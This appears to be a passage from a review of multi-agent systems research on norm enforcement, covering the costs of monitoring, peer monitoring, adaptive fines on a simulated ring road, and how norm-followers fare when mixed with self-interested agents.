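More inspections usually increase compliance, but they also raise enforcement costs. The 2014 study by Fagundes and colleagues simulates this trade-off in a network of lanes divided into cells. Agents enter and leave through gateways, with random origins and destinations, and move one cell at a time. Each move succeeds 99% of the time; otherwise, the agent stays where it is.

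Each agent knows its own position but not the others', so it can't see them to avoid them. Eight norms, one for each lane, keep the agents apart by prescribing a direction of travel. An agent caught going the wrong way has to turn round and incurs a penalty. All the agents are self-interested and know the norms and the exact probability of being caught.

Fagundes and colleagues varied the detection probability from 1% to 13% and ran each simulation for a million time steps. The enforcer's income came from penalties. Its monitoring cost rose exponentially with the detection probability and the number of agents, and each sanction cost another 0.05 reward units.

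With ten agents in the lanes at a time, the enforcer's profit was highest at a detection probability of 3%. Enforcement remained profitable up to about 9% and ran at a loss beyond that. Monitoring becomes more expensive as detection rises, and agents that fear being caught presumably commit fewer violations that can be penalised.

The ticket example shows why an enforcer may profit from weak enforcement. Suppose riders make 1,000 trips. If the operator inspects 4% of them, nobody buys a ticket and it collects 40 fines of 60, or 2,400. If it inspects 6%, everybody buys a ticket and it collects no fines. That would suit a rail operator, which now earns 3,000 in fares. The enforcer in the lanes sells no tickets, so full compliance leaves it with monitoring costs and no income.

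Fagundes and colleagues warn that a detection probability of 3% may leave so many coordination problems that the norms no longer serve their purpose. Their published graph shows cost, income and profit but not the coordination problems, so a designer can't use it to judge how much enforcement improves the traffic. The longer version, *Imperfect norm enforcement in stochastic environments* (2014), measures efficiency by the number of violations. This is closer to what a designer needs, but it includes violations that obstruct no one, such as those in an empty lane.

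The short paper also gives the penalty as 0.1 reward units in the text but 1.0 in the formal template for the norms. After the cost of carrying out the sanction, the enforcer would keep 0.05 or 0.95, respectively. At a detection probability of 3%, an agent's expected penalty for each step in the wrong direction is either 0.003 or 0.03. The peak at 3% therefore illustrates the trade-off but is a poor guide to how strictly another system should enforce its norms.

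Income rose with the number of agents. Fagundes and colleagues suggest that admitting more agents could make some norms profitable if detection cost the same however many there were, though in their simulation the cost depends on the number. Their suggestion might hold for a camera that can check any number of passing cars, but not for inspectors who have to walk through every carriage.

### Paying agents to watch one another

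An institution can leave some of the monitoring to others. Yan and colleagues distinguish enforcement by a single authority, by a group of agents such as police, and by each agent on itself. The choice affects who bears the cost and can change how much monitoring takes place.

*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) analyses a system whose members check one another's posts and are paid only when they find a bad one. If nobody posted anything bad, members would earn nothing by checking and would stop. Perfect enforcement is therefore impossible when members violate the norm strategically, but the organisation can make bad posts as rare as it likes.

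Suppose a monitor needs to earn one token per check on average, and the organisation wants only 2% of posts to be bad. The organisation should pay 50 tokens for each bad post found, because the rate of bad posts is then stable only at 2%. Below 2%, checking would no longer be worthwhile, so monitoring would fall and agents would post more bad material. Above 2%, monitoring would increase and bad posts would become less attractive.

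The amount of monitoring depends on how tempting a bad post is. If an undetected bad post is worth four times as much as a good one, and a detected one is worth nothing, agents are indifferent between the two when monitors check 75% of posts, because a bad post then has a one-in-four chance of earning four times as much.

The designer can therefore predict the rate of violations, even though nobody can predict whether a particular post will be bad. However, this result is a mathematical equilibrium, which requires that a monitor is always available and that the agents adjust their behaviour until neither side can gain by changing it. That adjustment could take a long time in a real forum.

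In *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance*, Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues distinguish punishment, which only penalizes the violator, from sanction, through which the violator also learns that it has broken a norm. They built agents that adjust how severely they respond to defectors. In their simulations, sanction maintained cooperation more effectively than punishment and at a lower enforcement cost. This could be because an agent that learns about the norm may keep obeying it when nobody is punishing violations.

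Mistakes add to the cost of enforcement. In *The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms*, Anagnou, Polani and Salge simulated the evolution of norms in societies with different amounts of random error. The noisier societies were generally smaller and more selfish, and their members kept punishing one another. The noise did not evolve away, and in some cases it increased. An estimate of enforcement cost that counts only correct punishments can therefore be far too low.

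### When obedience defeats the purpose

Even perfect enforcement at no cost does not guarantee an efficient system, because the norm itself may be bad. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) gives the example of a 10-kilometre road with a speed limit of 15 km/h. The designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a car that obeys the limit needs at least 40.

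One remedy is to raise the limit to 20 km/h, which lets a car finish in half an hour. Another is to apply the limit only in heavy traffic, or only on the first half of the road. Dell'Anna and colleagues also suggest leaving the norm unchanged and cutting its fine from €10,000 to €5, so that more drivers break it.

Cutting the fine seems strange here, since drivers still pay €5 for doing what the designer wants. It makes more sense when a system works best if only some agents comply. The fine can then act as a price that determines who is exempt, though the exemption goes to the agents most willing to pay, who may not be those who need it most.

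### Learning which fine works

The 2019 study by Dell'Anna and colleagues describes a supervisor program that adjusts fines while a system is running. Their test case is a simulated two-lane ring road, where the city council wants to keep journeys short and prevent cars from stopping. Traffic may be light or heavy, and an obstacle may or may not block part of the outer lane. Each of these four situations can have its own fine for speeding.

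The supervisor records the situation, whether cars obey the limit, and whether the road meets the council's objectives. It uses these records to train a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. It then uses the network to estimate how often the road meets its objectives when cars obey the norm and when they break it.

If the results are unsatisfactory, the supervisor can revise the fine in two ways. The "synergy" method determines only whether there should be more or fewer violations, and then chooses the closest untried fine that should have this effect. The "sensitivity" method also estimates how large the change should be. If $\theta$ is the current probability of a violation, $P(O)$ the probability of meeting the objectives, and $\tau$ the target for that probability, the supervisor looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ such that

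$$P(O)+\frac{\partial P(O)}{\partial\theta}\,\Delta\theta\ge\tau.$$

With one norm, the derivative is the probability of meeting the objectives when cars violate the norm minus the probability when they obey it.

Suppose the road's objectives are met 90% of the time when cars obey the limit and 50% of the time when they don't. If the violation rate is 60%, the success rate is $0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.5=66\%$. Each percentage-point drop in the violation rate raises the success rate by $0.9-0.5=0.4$ points, so reaching a target of 80% requires the violation rate to fall by 35 points, to 25%.

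The supervisor then uses the drivers' preferences to find a suitable fine. The study has four types of driver. Three like to drive fast and would pay up to 2, up to 1, or nothing to do so, while the fourth is cautious. If the types are equally common, a fine of 1 leaves at most half the drivers with a reason to speed, a fine of 2 leaves a quarter, and a fine of 3 leaves none. In this example, the supervisor would choose a fine of 2.

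The records could mislead the supervisor about what causes good traffic. Cars in a jam obey the speed limit because they can't go any faster, so the supervisor may see obedience alongside halted traffic and conclude that more speeding would help. The network accounts for the number of cars and any obstacle on the road, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### How quickly the supervisor finds a good fine

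Dell'Anna and colleagues tested speed limits of 3 and 8 metres per second, each with three mixtures of drivers, for a total of six scenarios. There were four possible fines in each of four situations, which made 256 configurations. They started the search from each one and counted the steps needed to reach the target.

The sensitivity method took 4.98 steps on average and the synergy method 14.73. Three search methods that did not use what the supervisor had learned averaged 92.39 steps, but that figure exaggerates the gain because one of them took 209.44. The best of the three took 31.48 and beat the synergy method in two of the six scenarios.

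The uninformed methods were also a weak standard of comparison. In one scenario, 65 of the 256 configurations met the target, so picking configurations at random without repeating any would find one after about three changes on average. The best uninformed method took 13.84 steps and the sensitivity method took 6.02. These counts include steps back to earlier configurations, so the comparison is not exact, but even the sensitivity method seems to have had no advantage over random picking in that scenario.

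Its advantage was clearer when good configurations were scarce. In a mostly cautious population with a limit of only 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h), just ten configurations met the target, and all of them required some violations. For example, when traffic was light and there was an obstacle, between 9% and 17% of cars had to break the limit. With the higher limit, full compliance gave the best results in the same situation. A designer who measured success by compliance alone would have chosen the wrong fine for the lower limit.

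A later study by Dell'Anna and the same colleagues, *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, added a norm about the distance between cars. It again used 256 configurations, this time combining 16 possible pairs of fines in each of two situations, and compared six ways of revising the fines in twelve experiments.

The table shows two of these methods in six of the experiments. Simple synergy decides separately for each norm whether violations should rise or fall. Joint sensitivity calculates how much the violation rates of both norms should change together. The column for random choice gives the calculated average number of changes a random search would need if it never tried the same configuration twice.

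| Configurations that met the target | Random choice | Simple synergy | Joint sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 of 256 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 84 of 256 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 18 of 256 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 6 of 256 | 35.7 | 5.5 | 12.4 |
| 4 of 256 | 50.4 | 33.4 | 8.0 |
| 3 of 256 | 63.3 | 20.6 | 12.2 |

A random search would explore about 1% of the configurations on average in the easiest experiment and about 25% in the hardest. Dell'Anna and colleagues give these averages as 62.5% and 98.8%, and so claim a much larger advantage over random search. Their figures are the worst cases, in which the search tries every bad configuration before it finds a good one. Joint sensitivity was about five times as fast as random choice in the hardest experiment, but learning offered little gain in the easiest.

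This difference matters in practice because the supervisor learns by imposing fines on a running system. Each unsuccessful step means a period of bad traffic and drivers paying fines that serve no purpose. If many possible fines would work, an operator could try a few instead of training a network. Training is more useful when few would work, since 12 failed attempts are much better than 63.

More detailed calculations did not always help. One method estimated the change needed in each norm's fine as if violations of the other norm would stay the same, then changed both fines at once. It took an average of 52 steps in the hardest experiment, the most of the six methods. Joint sensitivity avoids this mistake but requires more computation as the number of norms grows.

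### What the supervisor has to know

These results depend on accurate estimates of the drivers' preferences, which stayed the same throughout. The supervisor also detected every violation, though it did not fine a car again for breaking the same norm until the car had completed a lap. The studies therefore show how quickly a designer can correct a bad fine when the agents' behavior is already predictable.

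Even with accurate information about agents' preferences, a supervisor can work out only an upper limit on violations. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a case in which all agents have a reason to violate a norm that has no fine, but only 30% do. The supervisor wants fewer violations. It chooses a fine of 4 because fines of 1, 2 and 3 could each leave more than 30% of agents with a reason to violate the norm. A fine of 2 would have worked, but the supervisor can discover this only by trying it.

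Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest that a supervisor with uncertain information could treat the calculated rate as a prediction and update that prediction while observing the agents. If the agents' preferences changed, the supervisor would also have to reconsider fines that had failed earlier. They leave both extensions to future work, along with tests of how well the method works with many norms.

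### Societies of norm-followers

Fines cost less to administer when many agents obey without them, but these agents may do badly when mixed with agents that don't. Cristiano Castelfranchi, Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci studied this in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (1998). Their agents search for food and can attack each other to take it. Norm-followers respect other agents' possession of food, while utility-maximisers attack when they expect to gain.

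Earlier, similar simulations had compared societies in which every agent used the same strategy. The norm-following society had the fewest attacks, the highest average strength and the smallest differences in strength. In this setting, following a norm was more efficient for the group than calculating the benefit of each attack.

When Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci mixed norm-followers with agents that did not follow the norm, the norm-followers alone bore the burden of the norm, and the others benefited from their restraint. The norm-followers recovered when they could remember who had cheated and stop respecting those agents' property. Sharing this information with neighbours helped further, because an agent could then recognise a cheater it had never met. In Lopez y Lopez's later work, simulated rebels also benefited from other agents' compliance.

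In *Friends No More* (Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, 2006), agents enforce a norm without a central authority by refusing to deal with violators. This penalty substantially reduced the number of victims, although the agents could not always exclude a violator completely. An operator can get some enforcement this way without paying inspectors, but other members still suffer losses before they identify a violator.

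Selfish members of a group can also avoid the burden of enforcing a norm. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models a population in which some agents share with humans and enforce this norm to their own disadvantage. When selfish agents are in the majority, they do better than the enforcers, so the enforcers tend to disappear. As a solution, the paper proposes a "pragmatic" enforcer, which enforces the norm when there are enough others like it and otherwise behaves selfishly.

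Under certain conditions, and if agents very rarely change type at random, a population of pragmatic and selfish agents spends at least half its time close to a state in which everyone is a pragmatic enforcer. This makes the norm more durable, but it also makes an individual harder to predict, because someone dealing with a pragmatic agent needs to know both the norm and what kinds of agents make up the rest of the population.

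A system without official norms may still become orderly. Troitzsch (2018), in *Can Lawlike Rules Emerge without the Intervention of Legislators?*, simulated drivers travelling between home and work on intersecting streets. Lawlike rules that nobody had designed emerged from the drivers' individual actions. A fair test of a designed norm should therefore give the agents in the comparison system time to develop their own habits.

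### Barriers, fines and no norms compared

In the evidence below on the three approaches, "enforcement" means fines or other sanctions on agents that can take them into account.

| | Regimentation | Enforcement | No official norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | High for the blocked action, as long as the barrier works | High if the designer knows the agents' preferences and beliefs | Low at first, higher if shared habits emerge |
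| Efficiency | Good if every violation is harmful | Good if the norm and the sanction both suit the situation | Depends on how much the agents' interests conflict |
| Flexibility | Low, because the barrier also blocks useful violations | High, because agents can violate a norm when they have enough to gain | Highest, but others may bear the cost |
| Cost to the operator | Building and maintaining barriers | Monitoring, sanctions and mistakes | None for enforcement, but possible losses from conflict |

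Researchers have measured some of these differences, though usually by comparing only two approaches. Neufeld's Pac-Man experiment compared blocking forbidden moves with penalising them, and *Avalon-M1* compared groups of language-model agents with and without punishment. The food simulations compared norm-followers with agents that calculated their own advantage.

Other entries in the table rest mainly on argument, including the flexibility of enforcement in an open system and the claim that norms reduce the need for agents to observe one another and negotiate. The lane simulation would be a good test of the second claim because its agents cannot see one another. A researcher could remove the direction norms and count the collisions, or let agents buy information about others' positions and compare how much they buy with and without the norms.

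Evidence about people is more limited. *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives* (Dybalova, 2017) tested norms with sanctions in mixed teams of people and software agents playing a game called Colored Trails. The experiments confirmed that norms can coordinate such teams and vary how much freedom their members have. They show that the approach is workable, but not that it requires fewer resources than barriers or direct instructions.

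Most comparisons of overhead also leave out the agents' own computation. Keeping track of deadlines greatly slowed planning in Gasparini and colleagues' sea patrol scenario. If every agent has to track deadlines, the extra computation could take more resources than the negotiations that the norms make unnecessary.
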